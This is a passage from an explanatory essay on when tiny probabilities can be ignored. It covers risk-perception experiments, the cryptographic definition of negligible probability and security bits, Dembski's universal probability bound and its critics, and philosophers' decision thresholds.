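The participants also chose a policy for 2,000 games. Over 2,000 games, a risk of one in 10,000 per game gives an 18% chance of at least one total loss, and a risk of 15 in 10,000 gives a 95% chance. Even so, among those in the second group who chose the same option for every game, slightly more chose the larger gain. A second experiment with 485 people used risks about ten times larger, which gave the safer option a much higher expected value. In a single choice, a small majority still preferred the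 riskier option when both had some risk, but this preference disappeared over 2,000 games.

The most anyone could lose was 70 cents, so the study provides little evidence about how people treat a one-in-10,000 chance of death. But it is evidence against the simplest version of Buffon's premise, that a small enough probability has no effect on what people do.

### One trip or forty thousand

Slovic and colleagues found that people responded more strongly to the risk of driving when it was stated for a lifetime than for a single trip. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million killed the traveller and one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the probabilities come to about 1% for death and 33% for disabling injury. They gave the single-trip figures to 41 people and the lifetime figures to 38 others. In the first group, 10% expected to change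 how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the second expected to wear one more often. Support for compulsory protection was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

Each group also read an argument, the first that belts were "just not necessary" and the second that they were quite important, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the numbers. The answers were also only predictions about behaviour.

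Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, ran a cleaner test with 1,076 people online. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose between a certain loss of 45 cents and a 1% chance of losing $45. Half of them saw the 1% figure, and the rest saw the 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. In the first round, about 58% of the first group chose the certain loss, compared with 70% of the second. The gap lasted through all 15 rounds, even after people had seen a loss happen. (One participant in a hundred played for real money.)

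The gap was 15 percentage points among 2,076 people when the same choice was presented as flood insurance. It was only about six points among 1,019 people living in flood-prone areas, and 72% of the people in this group who saw the yearly figure bought insurance anyway.

Both groups faced the same gamble in every round. If some participants ignore 1% but not 26%, whether a risk falls below their threshold depends on how it is described. A researcher who asks about single trips will therefore find that people ignore more risks than a researcher who asks about lifetimes, and neither has measured a threshold that holds for every description. Buffon's choice of a day instead of a year raises the same problem.

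### Frightening outcomes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for almost the opposite of what Buffon described. He means that an outcome can frighten people so much that they hardly consider how likely it is. They may then treat a small chance much as they would a large one, rather than as zero.

Sunstein draws on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome. For a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10, so people offered less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

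Some of the insurance results look similar. When Morone and Ozdemir asked the other half of their participants to name a price for full protection, the average was 136 units at a probability of 1% and 131 at 0.5%, although the expected losses were at most 5 and 2.5 units. Halving the amount at risk lowered the average price more than halving the probability did. Schade and colleagues found that, when the probability was vague, worry explained what people would pay much better than their own estimates of the probability did.

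This may be why the bids at 1% split into two groups, with people who picture the loss bidding too much and the rest bidding nothing. Gibbon's lottery of death would lead people in the second group to picture the loss and bid too much, without changing the probability. Together, the experiments give little support for a shared threshold. Many people do behave as if some small risks were zero, but which risks they ignore varies with the person, the hazard and the wording.

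### What people ignore and what they should ignore

Experiments can therefore weaken Buffon's argument by testing its factual premise. He could reply that he meant only sensible people, and that those who overpay for insurance are not sensible. But he would then need to identify sensible people without relying on whether they ignore small risks. Otherwise, the premise would be true by definition.

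Even if an experiment found that every driver ignored the risk of a single trip, it wouldn't follow that they were right to. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-3.5-million risk of death costs $2.86 a trip. If a seat belt removes about half of that risk and takes five seconds to fasten, the time spent fastening it is worth about $1,000 an hour, so going without one would be a mistake even if many people did it.

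Slovic and colleagues defend ignoring some risks because it saves attention, much as Adler would defend a regulatory cutoff. Saving attention is a good reason for a driver not to think about his television exploding, but a much weaker reason not to wear a seat belt, since he can fasten it out of habit without thinking about the risk.

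## Negligible probability in cryptography since 1982

Cryptographers decide how improbable a successful attack should be and build a system to match, whereas experimenters look for a threshold in what people already do. Cryptographers can choose this probability because it usually depends on the length of a key, and a longer key requires few extra resources.

### Why secrecy comes with a chance of failure

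Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can hide a message perfectly only if the key is at least as long as the message. People want to protect gigabytes of data with a 16-byte key, so they give up perfect secrecy, and an attacker may then guess the key by luck. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt. An attacker with unlimited time could always work out the secret key from the published one. A useful definition of security therefore has to limit the attacker's computing power and allow a small chance that the attack succeeds.

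In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted to let two people play poker over the telephone without leaking even the colour of a card. Since an opponent can always guess "red" and be right half the time, they required that no opponent with feasible computing power be able to guess correctly with probability p + ε, where p is the success rate of the best blind guess and ε is any non-negligible amount. By "impossible" they meant only computationally infeasible.

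The older public-key systems could not meet this standard, because they always turned the same message into the same ciphertext. An attacker who suspected that a message was "yes" could encrypt "yes" and compare the ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali made the sender add randomness. The receiver publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and y, a number that is not a square modulo either prime. For each bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n for a 0 or yx² mod n for a 1.

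Suppose the secret primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and y is 6. With x = 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61. The receiver divides both by 7 and gets remainders of 2 and 5. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 23 stands for 0 and 61 for 1. A different x would have given different numbers for the same bits. Anyone can factor 77, but for primes with hundreds of digits, nobody had a fast way to tell the two kinds of number apart without knowing the primes.

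Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, proved that their system is secure if this problem is hard, but acknowledged that they could not prove that it is hard.

### The formal definition of negligible

In the 1984 paper the size of the primes depends on a security parameter, and the attacker's advantage has to shrink as the parameter grows. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, give the definition that cryptographers now use. A function f(n) is negligible if, for every constant c > 0, there is some n₀ such that

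|f(n)| < 1/n^c for all n ≥ n₀

So a negligible function eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n^100 and every other function of that form, and stays below it.

The function 2^-n is negligible. When n increases by one, 2^-n halves, while 1/n^c shrinks only by a factor of (n/(n + 1))^c, which approaches 1 as n grows. So for any c, 2^-n eventually becomes smaller than 1/n^c and stays smaller. For c = 10, it stays smaller from n = 59 onward. The function 1/n^10 also tends to zero, but it is not negligible, because it is larger than 1/n^11 for every n above 1.

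The reason for such a demanding definition is that attackers try more than once. Suppose each try succeeds with a negligible probability f(n) and the attacker makes n^d tries. By the union bound, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most n^d × f(n). The definition holds for every constant, so it holds for c + d, and once n is large enough

n^d × f(n) < n^d × 1/n^(c+d) = 1/n^c

If an event has negligible probability on each try, the probability that it happens at least once in polynomially many tries is also negligible. With a security parameter n of 128, for example, n³ is about two million, and that many tries raise a probability of 2^-128 only to about 2^-107. No fixed threshold has this property. A probability of one in two million is below Borel's human threshold, but an event with that probability is more likely than not to happen at least once in two million independent tries.

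That answers the objection about many small risks adding up, at least for attackers limited to a polynomial number of tries (such as n³ or n^10, as opposed to 2^n). But the definition is about what happens as n grows without limit, and a real system has one value of n. The number 2^-60 is the value of 2^-n at n = 60 and also of 1/n^10 at n = 64. The first function is negligible and the second isn't, so the formal definition doesn't apply to a single number such as 2^-60.

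For a particular system, the definition can even count the larger of two probabilities as negligible and not the smaller. Boneh and Shoup list 2^-√n among the negligible functions and 1/n^100 among those that are not. At n = 128 the first is about one in 2,500 and the second is 2^-700, so a designer choosing between them as the probability of a break would pick the second. Boneh and Shoup warn that such definitions capture the ordinary meaning of "negligible" "only very crudely". For ordinary purposes they call an attacker's advantage negligible if it may as well be zero, such as 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31.

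### What a number of bits measures

Engineers state the security of a real system in bits, which can measure either the work an attack requires or the probability of a failure that has only one opportunity to occur. In the first sense, a strength of s bits traditionally means that an attacker needs about 2^s operations to break the system, according to the draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the second sense, s bits means a failure probability of 2^-s.

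| Bits | Time to try every key, at 10^13 keys a second | Time at 10^21 keys a second | Probability of a one-off failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 seconds | About a billionth of a second | 9 × 10^-13 |
| 80 | 3,800 years | 20 minutes | 8 × 10^-25 |
| 112 | 16 trillion years | 165,000 years | 2 × 10^-34 |
| 128 | 10^18 years | 11 billion years | 3 × 10^-39 |
| 256 | 4 × 10^56 years | 4 × 10^48 years | 9 × 10^-78 |

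(The slower speed assumes 10,000 computers that each try a billion keys a second. The faster one is roughly the number of hashes, a comparable kind of operation, that all the world's Bitcoin miners compute each second.)

When several parties compute something jointly from private data, designers often accept a 2^-40 chance, about one in a trillion, that cheating goes unnoticed in one run. They accept it because the cheater can't search through the possibilities offline on a fast computer. Forty bits would be far too few against an attacker who could, since 2^40 operations are feasible.

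A key's strength in bits can also be less than its length, because there may be a faster attack than trying every key. Anyone who can factor a large number can break RSA, a widely used public-key system. NIST rates a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of strength and a 15,360-bit key at 256 bits. It adds that progress in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number to compare different types of algorithm. It rates the newer algorithms by whether they are at least as hard to break as a standard cipher or hash function.

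Prime testing gives an example of a one-off failure. RSA keys need large primes, and software finds them with a random test that can mistake a composite number for a prime. Each round of the usual test, called Miller–Rabin, makes this mistake with a probability of at most 1/4, so t rounds bring it down to at most 4^-t, or 2^-2t. For one signature algorithm, NIST's standard of 2013 asked for 56 rounds at a strength of 112 bits and 64 rounds at 128 bits, if the software used no other test. The permitted error was therefore 2^-112 or 2^-128, the same exponent as the attack cost. (A quarter is the worst case. Composites picked at random nearly always fail the first round, and the standard asked for only a handful of rounds for RSA primes.)

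It isn't obvious that these exponents should match. If ten billion people each generated two primes with an error probability of 2^-80 per prime, the probability of any mistake would be about 2 × 10^-14. It is hard to argue that anyone needs a lower error probability, but the extra rounds of testing take so little time that there is little reason to leave them out.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) gives even smaller probabilities. The method, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel, and NIST believes that it will resist attacks by quantum computers. It adds noise to equations, and the noise can leave the two computers with different keys. NIST puts the probability of this at 2^-138.8, 2^-164.8 or 2^-174.8, depending on the version, on the assumption that certain functions behave as if they were random. The middle figure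 is about 2 × 10^-50, close to Borel's threshold for the cosmos.

In an evaluation for CRYPTREC, a Japanese government programme, the cryptography company PQShield (2026) calls these rates "non-zero but negligible" and safe in operation. They are far lower than accidental failures require, since two computers that end up with different keys can simply start again, and most users would put up with that once in a trillion connections. The better reason for such low rates is that an attacker may search for messages that cause failures, each of which can reveal something about the secret key. The probability of failure then affects how much computation an attack takes.

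Teachers sometimes defend a one-off number by comparing it with a familiar risk, as Buffon did. *The negligible, the noticeable and the overwhelming*, a University of Tartu lesson for students, calls a failure probability of 2^-90 acceptable because a disaster to the building is more likely. The comparison is true, but it doesn't justify 2^-90 in particular. A building that burns down once in a thousand years has a probability of about 2^-35 of catching fire in any given second, so the same argument would allow a failure probability trillions of times higher.

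### The attacker's budget

Attack costs are usually justified better than this. The designer assumes a budget for the attacker, multiplies the number of tries it allows by the probability that each one succeeds, and picks a key long enough to make the product tiny.

Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a determined and wealthy attacker. If each computer tries a billion keys a second, the probability of finding a particular 128-bit key is

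10^13 tries per second × 3.16 × 10^8 seconds × 2^-128 ≈ 9 × 10^-18

An attacker with the speed of the whole Bitcoin network would be a hundred million times more likely to succeed, but the probability of success after ten years would still be only about one in a billion.

Cryptographers can ignore these probabilities without treating them as zero. Suppose one 128-bit key protected all the wealth in the world, roughly $500 trillion. The expected loss from ten years of attack by the 10,000 computers would be about half a cent. Ignoring the risk is consistent with the ordinary expected value rule, because the loss has an upper limit and the probability is much smaller than one over that limit in dollars.

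The calculation can also run backwards. If the attacker can afford T tries and the designer will accept a total probability of δ, the key needs

n ≥ log₂(T) + log₂(1/δ) bits

The 10,000 computers make about 2^71 tries in ten years, and the Bitcoin network would make about 2^98. If the designer accepts one chance in a billion, or about 2^-30, that the attacker finds the key, it must be about 101 bits long against the computers and 128 bits against the network. The attacker's budget determines only 71 or 98 of those bits. The rest depend on δ, the chance the designer accepts, and cryptography has no rule for choosing it. Borel faced the same choice when he divided one in a million by the population of the earth.

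The choice of the threshold δ matters less in cryptography, because lowering it takes little extra computation. AES, the standard cipher, scrambles each block of data ten times with a 128-bit key and fourteen times with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes about 40% more work and makes a lucky guess 3 × 10^38 times less likely. If two designers disagree about δ by a factor of a million, they can meet the stricter threshold by adding 20 bits to the key.

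The probability of a successful attack also depends on how many keys the attacker targets. If a billion people have encrypted the same known block of data under different 128-bit keys, an attacker who doesn't mind whose key he finds can check each guessed key against all the ciphertexts at once. For the Bitcoin-sized attacker, the union bound on the probability of finding at least one key in ten years is then about 0.9, and the actual probability is around 0.6. Such an attack would also need a vast amount of fast storage, but the possibility is a reason to choose longer keys when many people share a system.

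### Levels with expiry dates

The argument depends on what attackers can afford, so its conclusions go out of date. The US government's standard cipher of 1977 had a 56-bit key. In the 1990s American export rules limited much of the software sold abroad to 40-bit keys, and in 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on a network of ordinary workstations. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

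NIST later attached dates to its levels. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), a blog's copy of the NIST table, lists 80 bits as acceptable through 2010, deprecated from 2011 to 2013 and forbidden for new protection from 2014. The 112-bit level was to last through 2030. Going from 80 to 112 bits makes a key search about four billion times longer. If computing power doubles every two years, attackers need 64 years to make up the difference, so the new level allowed for faster machines and left a good deal of margin.

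In their latest draft on key management, Barker and Barker (2025) removed the dates and referred readers to a companion document. In a 2024 draft of that document, NIST discussed moving from 112-bit to 128-bit security and, for public-key systems, to algorithms that resist quantum computers. A timetable reproduced by NAESB, a standards body for the American energy industry, deprecates RSA signatures with 112-bit security after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. It also disallows RSA signatures with 128-bit security or more after 2035, because a large quantum computer would factor the number in a longer RSA key in far fewer than 2^128 steps.

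An attack may also come long after the message is sent. An attacker can store encrypted traffic and wait for better machines, so NIST tells users to consider how long the data must stay secret. If an algorithm is secure until the end of 2050, users shouldn't encrypt data with it after 2040 if the data must stay secret for ten years. Neither Buffon nor Borel put an end date on his threshold, although mortality and road traffic also change over time.

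### When the mathematics gives way

All these calculations assume that the attacker has no shortcut better than guessing keys. If every key is equally likely, a single guess finds a 128-bit key with probability 2^-128. People can have only a credence that no shortcut exists. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a practical shortcut will be found should have a credence of at least about one in a million that the cipher will be broken, however long the key.

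An estimate of how hard a system is to break can fall when a better attack is found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed signature system that had already been through two years of expert review. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The keys had not changed, so the earlier figure of 64 bits was based on the best attack then known. The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened AES with seven of its ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, though the full cipher remains unbroken.

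HAWK's designers could recover the lost strength by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of the system's appeal. Longer keys do not always help. SIKE, another candidate for NIST's quantum-resistant standards, was so badly flawed that researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

HAWK was only a candidate, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptography that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, which rely on different mathematics, and they are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead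 of several years from now.

They named no algorithm and gave no figure for the cost of an attack, so outsiders can't tell which bit levels are too high, or by how much. But if the weaknesses have always existed, any estimate of attack cost that they invalidate was wrong from the start, and assuming a richer attacker would not have corrected it. The newer standards are not proved secure either. NIST bases the security of ML-KEM on the "presumed hardness" of a mathematical problem. Years of failed attempts to solve the problem make that presumption reasonable, but they do not justify putting the probability that it is false anywhere near 2^-128.

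### Why an agent cannot copy the method

If the mathematics holds, a cryptographic designer who thinks 2^-80 is too large can reduce it to 2^-128 by increasing the security parameter, which Boneh and Shoup compare to a dial. In Pascal's mugging, Pascal may believe that the mugger has one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering, but he has no parameter he can increase to make that probability smaller. The formal definition of "negligible" doesn't help him either, because it applies to a probability that shrinks as a parameter grows, and he has only one number.

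Lengthening a key also doesn't raise the value of what it protects, so each added bit lowers the expected loss. In Pascal's mugging, however, the mugger can offset a smaller probability by promising a larger payoff.

People can sometimes pay to make a real-world danger less likely, but it rarely costs as little as lengthening a cryptographic key. Suppose each asteroid defence system has an even chance of stopping an asteroid and fails independently of the others. Each additional system halves the risk, just as each additional bit in a key halves the chance of a lucky guess. Reducing the probability that all the systems fail to 2^-128 would therefore take 128 systems.

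## Bounds calculated from the size and age of the universe

In *The Design Inference* (1998), the American mathematician and philosopher William Dembski counted the attempts at producing an event that could be made in the whole observable universe, much as a cryptographer counts the guesses an attacker could make. He concluded that an event does not happen by chance if its probability is below about 10^-150 and someone can specify it independently of its happening. He called this threshold the universal probability bound.

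Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. He used the bound to argue for this view, but most biologists reject his argument. One can accept the bound and still reject the argument, because the argument also requires a credible estimate of the probability of some organism, or part of one, evolving.

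### From one journal to the whole universe

Like Borel, Dembski makes the threshold smaller as the opportunities for an event increase. He imagines three psychologists who want to keep results due to chance out of the scientific literature. Alice edits a journal that will consider at most 1.2 million experiments before it closes. To keep the chance of any false positive below a half, she needs a threshold of about 6 × 10^-7 per experiment. Bob reads 200 journals, which could receive 720 million experiments, so he needs 10^-9. Cathy wants to protect all of science for a thousand years and needs 10^-16.

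Dembski asks where this will end, and answers that physics sets a limit. Anyone who specifies an event must consist of at least one particle, and must change state to do it. The number of specifications in the history of the universe therefore can't exceed the number of changes of state:

10^80 particles × 10^45 changes per second × 10^25 seconds = 10^150

He wants the total probability to stay below a half, so the threshold is half of 10^-150, or 5 × 10^-151.

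Dembski's multiplication is correct, but he set two of the factors high. He based the rate of change on the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, which he took as the shortest physically meaningful time. A second contains 1.9 × 10^43 Planck times, so his figure of 10^45 changes per second is about 54 times too high. He described 10^25 seconds as a billion times the age of the universe, but it is about 23 million times. With the measured values, the product is 8 × 10^140. Stephen Meyer, another advocate of intelligent design, used 10^140 in a 2009 book, and course notes from the University of Utah include a question for students about whether that is a sensible limit.

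Overcounting opportunities only makes the threshold stricter, so these errors don't weaken Dembski's case. His choice of a half is harder to defend, because nobody should be confident that something will never happen if its chance of ever happening is just under a half. Limiting the total probability to one in a million would give a threshold of 10^-156. As in cryptography, the threshold depends on both the count of opportunities and a chosen limit on the total probability.

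### Lloyd's count of operations

The physicist Seth Lloyd made a more careful count, for a different purpose, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). He estimated that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, on about 10^90 bits since the big bang.

Energy limits the speed. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level can make at most 2E/πħ distinct changes per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. The speed of light limits how much matter counts, because nothing from beyond a certain distance has had time to reach us. If ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe, the energy within that distance is roughly ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations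 per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ (t/t_P)²

Here t_P is the Planck time. The second step works because the density of the universe is close to the value at which it would only just keep expanding. The age of the universe is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times, which squared is 6 × 10^121. Lloyd reached 10^120 by ignoring small numerical factors and rounding the age down. The number of bits comes from a separate limit, the greatest entropy the same matter could have. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to about 10^120.

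Energy limits account for most of the gap between 10^150 and 10^120. A proton has enough energy for about 10^24 changes per second. A particle would need 10^21 times as much energy to make 10^45 changes per second.

Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, rederives Lloyd's total as 10^120 to 10^123, depending on the numerical factors. He also conjectures that all the complex-celled life in Earth's history has performed at most about 10^60 operations, even if protein fibres in cells process information by quantum effects. The second figure is relevant to Dembski's method because Dembski counts specifications, and the only beings known to make specifications live on Earth.

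| What the count covers | Opportunities |
|---|---|
| Dembski, 1998 | 10^150 |
| Dembski's method with the measured age and Planck time | 8 × 10^140 |
| The same, with each particle limited to a proton's energy | 4 × 10^121 |
| Lloyd, operations in the observable universe | 10^120 |
| Kurian, operations by complex-celled life on Earth | 10^60 |

All of these are defensible answers to some question about opportunities, and the thresholds they imply differ by a factor of up to 10^90.

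Counting trials instead of specifications can give even larger numbers. Dembski points out that a million coin tosses contain about 10^300,000 different sets of 500,000 tosses. The probability that any given set is all heads is about 10^-150,515. Yet at least one set will be all heads about half the time, since this happens whenever half or more of the coins land heads. An event's probability can therefore be far below the bound in each trial even though the event is likely to happen in at least one of them. Dembski avoids this problem by counting only the sets that somebody has specified.

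### Five hundred coin tosses

Every exact sequence of 500 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^-500, or about 10^-150.5, which is just below Dembski's threshold. Anyone can produce such a sequence by tossing a coin for forty minutes, so the bound, like Borel's thresholds, can't apply to every event. This is why specification is needed.

Matching a sequence written down beforehand is different. Even if all eight billion people each wrote one down, the probability that the next 500 tosses would match any of their sequences would be only about 2 × 10^-141. If a match occurred, it would be sensible to conclude that somebody had cheated.

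Dembski also wants to use patterns that people notice only after the outcome, since nobody predicted the structure of a bacterium. He requires that someone could have constructed the pattern without knowing the outcome. One of his examples is a string of 100 coin tosses that looks random until the reader sees that it counts upwards in binary: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and so on. Bradley, in *Why Dembski's Design Inference Doesn't Work*, objects that the researchers who tested the polio vaccine fixed their pattern before the experiment, whereas Dembski looks for patterns in things that already exist.

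Bradley is right that this invites cherry-picking, but a prediction isn't always necessary. A run of 500 heads would be suspicious even if nobody had predicted it, because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than 2^101 descriptions have 100 bits or less, so the probability that 500 tosses will produce a sequence that such a description specifies exactly is below 2^101 × 2^-500, or about 10^-120.

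Dembski later built this into his formula. In 2005 he replaced his own count with Lloyd's and multiplied it by φ, the number of patterns at least as simple to describe as the one observed. Chance is ruled out, on this version, if

10^120 × φ × P < 1/2

where P is the probability of the pattern. For a pattern specified beforehand φ is 1, and the threshold is half of 10^-120. Dembski put φ at 10^20 for the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that drives some bacteria through water, which gives half of 10^-140.

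The second edition of the book, which Dembski wrote with the computer scientist Winston Ewert in 2023, uses another measure. Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, defines the specified complexity of an event E as

SC(E) = −log₂ P(E) − K(E)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest description that identifies the event. If "500 heads" takes 60 bits to write, its specified complexity is 440. A typical jumble of 500 tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so it scores around zero.

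A proof also supports this measure. Any event E that scores at least n has a probability of at most 2^-n × 2^-K(E). In a language where no description is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^-K(E) for all events add up to at most one, so the probability that at least one event scoring n or more will happen is at most 2^-n. This is the union bound again, with simpler events allowed a larger share of the total.

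The new version no longer requires the same count of opportunities for every case. In one example, a person sees ten new Chevrolet Malibus drive past in a row. Dembski imagines all the world's 1.4 billion vehicles in a single line that is reshuffled every minute for a century, which gives about 74 quadrillion opportunities, or 2^56. The coincidence would need a score of about 57 bits for the chance of seeing anything so striking to fall below one half.

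The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had already suggested that the threshold should depend on how complex an event is. In *To Properly Reflect Physicists' Reasoning about Randomness*, Finkelstein, Kosheleva and colleagues prove that no single measure of complexity can set the threshold consistently for every probability distribution. For any such measure, some interval counts as possible but can be cut into pieces so small that every piece counts as impossible.

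### The argument about evolution

*Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (2024), a review of the second edition on The Panda's Thumb, illustrates the main biological objection with a stretch of DNA 1,000 bases long. Suppose 4^600 of the 4^1000 possible sequences work at least as well as the one an organism has. The probability of picking one of them at random is 4^-400, or about 10^-241, far below Dembski's bound. But natural selection can keep each helpful change, just as someone tossing coins can keep the heads and rethrow only the tails. If each of 400 changes helps the organism by itself, a simple search that keeps every success would need about 1,600 tries on average, since each site has four possible bases.

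Real evolution is more complicated, and some mutations help only in combination. Biologists have to study the organism to find out whether a workable series of steps exists, and the size of the universe has no bearing on the answer.

Dembski's 2005 version accounts for selection by requiring P to be the probability under all natural processes, including evolution. The Panda's Thumb replies that this makes the rest of the method redundant, because showing that P is that small would already show that evolution is an implausible explanation. Ewert agreed in 2014 that it would be "deeply fallacious" to use the method to establish the improbability of evolution. Dembski writes that the probability of forming the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, with or without natural selection, is far from clear.

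Dembski and Ewert calculate a specified complexity of 215 bits for the folded shape of one protein, which corresponds to a probability of about 10^-65. With Lloyd's 10^120 opportunities, such an event would not be surprising. Their argument therefore depends on the switch to counting opportunities case by case, which must give a much smaller number, and on a correct value for P. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024) continues the criticism of the new measure. *How Not to Detect Design*, by the philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, had already criticized the first edition.

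### If the universe is larger than we can see

Dembski's and Lloyd's counts cover only the observable universe. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, any event with a probability above zero in a region of a given size will almost certainly happen in some region, so no universal threshold above zero can be right.

Dembski calls this reply the inflationary fallacy. He argues that if we know only that somebody won a lottery, we need separate evidence before assuming that the organizers sold enough tickets to make a winner likely. He adds that if we allowed unlimited opportunities for chance events, we could no longer rule out that Shakespeare was an imbecile who strung together apt phrases by luck.

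He is right to ask for separate evidence, but cosmologists have some. They proposed inflation, a burst of rapid early expansion, to explain features of the universe such as its nearly uniform temperature, and many versions of the theory imply a universe far larger than the part we can see. The worry about Shakespeare is also exaggerated. Even in an infinite universe, lucky imbeciles would be vastly rarer than talented playwrights, so a reader of *Hamlet* should still credit the talent. (Dembski denies that probabilities across regions with no causal contact make sense.)

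The size of the whole universe hardly matters for prediction. Montañez's 2026 essay *Implossibility* discusses Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book of 410 pages. The story's narrator says he has seen two books that vindicate particular people's lives. Montañez disputes this because even a hundred real words in a row would have a probability of at most about 2^-100, or 8 × 10^-31, if each word had an even chance of forming. He coins the word "implossible" for events that could happen but won't, and gives no numerical threshold.

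Montañez's answer is convincing for one narrator who opens books at random. But the library contains every vindication, and a librarian who lived beside one could find it. Similarly, we can be confident that nobody in our part of the universe will throw 500 heads in a row with a fair coin, even if somebody does elsewhere.

Explaining our own existence is different, because observers can exist only where life began. Even if life arose in only one region out of 10^200, we would find ourselves in a region where it had. Montañez includes life forming from non-life among his implossible events, but its probability, unlike that of a run of heads, is unknown.

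### One player and one stranger

A decision maker can use the counting argument when he faces many similar trials and knows the chance on each. Someone who plays the St Petersburg game once has only one trial. The count is then 1, so the threshold is just the total probability he is willing to ignore, which is what he was trying to find.

A universal bound is far too small to be a useful cutoff in the St. Petersburg game. Even a cutoff of half of 10^-120 gives a price of about $399, which hardly anyone would pay.

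These bounds are also hard to apply to Pascal's mugger, because Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a credence, or degree of belief. Counting all the strangers who have ever made wild promises wouldn't give him independent trials of whether magic exists, because if it doesn't, every promise that depends on it fails. He also can't use the number of particles in the universe to work out how likely the mugger is to be telling the truth.

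Even if Pascal applied the 10^-150 threshold to his credences, he would still hand over the wallet, because his credence of 10^-16 is 10^134 times higher. To get from even odds to a credence below the threshold, he would need about fifty independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more likely if the mugger is lying than if the offer is honest. Nobody has that much evidence about a stranger in an alley, so Pascal's credence in nearly every offer of this kind would remain above the threshold.

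Lloyd's figure might be more useful as a limit on the reward the mugger could deliver. A happy day must take at least one physical operation, so all the matter in the observable universe could not have produced more than about 10^120 happy days so far. If that were also the most that anyone could ever deliver, a promise with a probability below 10^-120 would be worth less than one happy day, and Pascal could refuse it under the ordinary expected value rule. But the future may allow more operations than the past, and physicists may be wrong about the limits. Pascal can't reasonably put the probability that the limit can be exceeded below 10^-120, and a mugger who claims magic powers is asking him to bet on that possibility.

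## Thresholds proposed by philosophers since 2014

Dembski wanted one bound for the whole universe, but the philosophers who have defended thresholds since 2014 mostly let them vary between decisions or between people. This gives them an answer to the objection that any particular cutoff is arbitrary. The economist Kenneth Arrow found Buffon's rule unsatisfactory in a 1951 survey of theories of choice under risk, partly because any cutoff seemed arbitrary to him. He also saw that the rule's advice can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, as it does in Martin Smith's example of the two kinds of asbestos.

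### Tolerances for decisions

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith argued that for any agent facing any gamble, there is some ε above zero such that the agent may rationally ignore outcomes less probable than ε. He let ε vary with the decision and did not propose a single value.

Smith argued that practical tasks never require infinite precision. A carpenter cutting an 80-centimetre shelf has done the job properly if the shelf is within a millimetre of that length. Engineers likewise give every part a tolerance. Making decisions is also a practical task, so he thought it must have some finite tolerance too.

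Smith used the rule on the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability, 1/2^n, gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches about 69 cents in this order, but it can approach any total in other orders, and nothing in the game makes one order the right one. A threshold leaves only finitely many terms, which have the same sum in every order. The game is then worth about 75 cents with a threshold of one in 1,000 and 72 cents with one in a million, so the exact threshold hardly matters here.

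The comparison with engineering has a weakness, because the error an engineer can tolerate depends on its consequences. A millimetre is tolerable in a shelf because it makes no difference to the books, but an engineer who cuts a part for a jet engine allows much less. By that standard, whether an outcome can be ignored should depend on its value as well as its probability.

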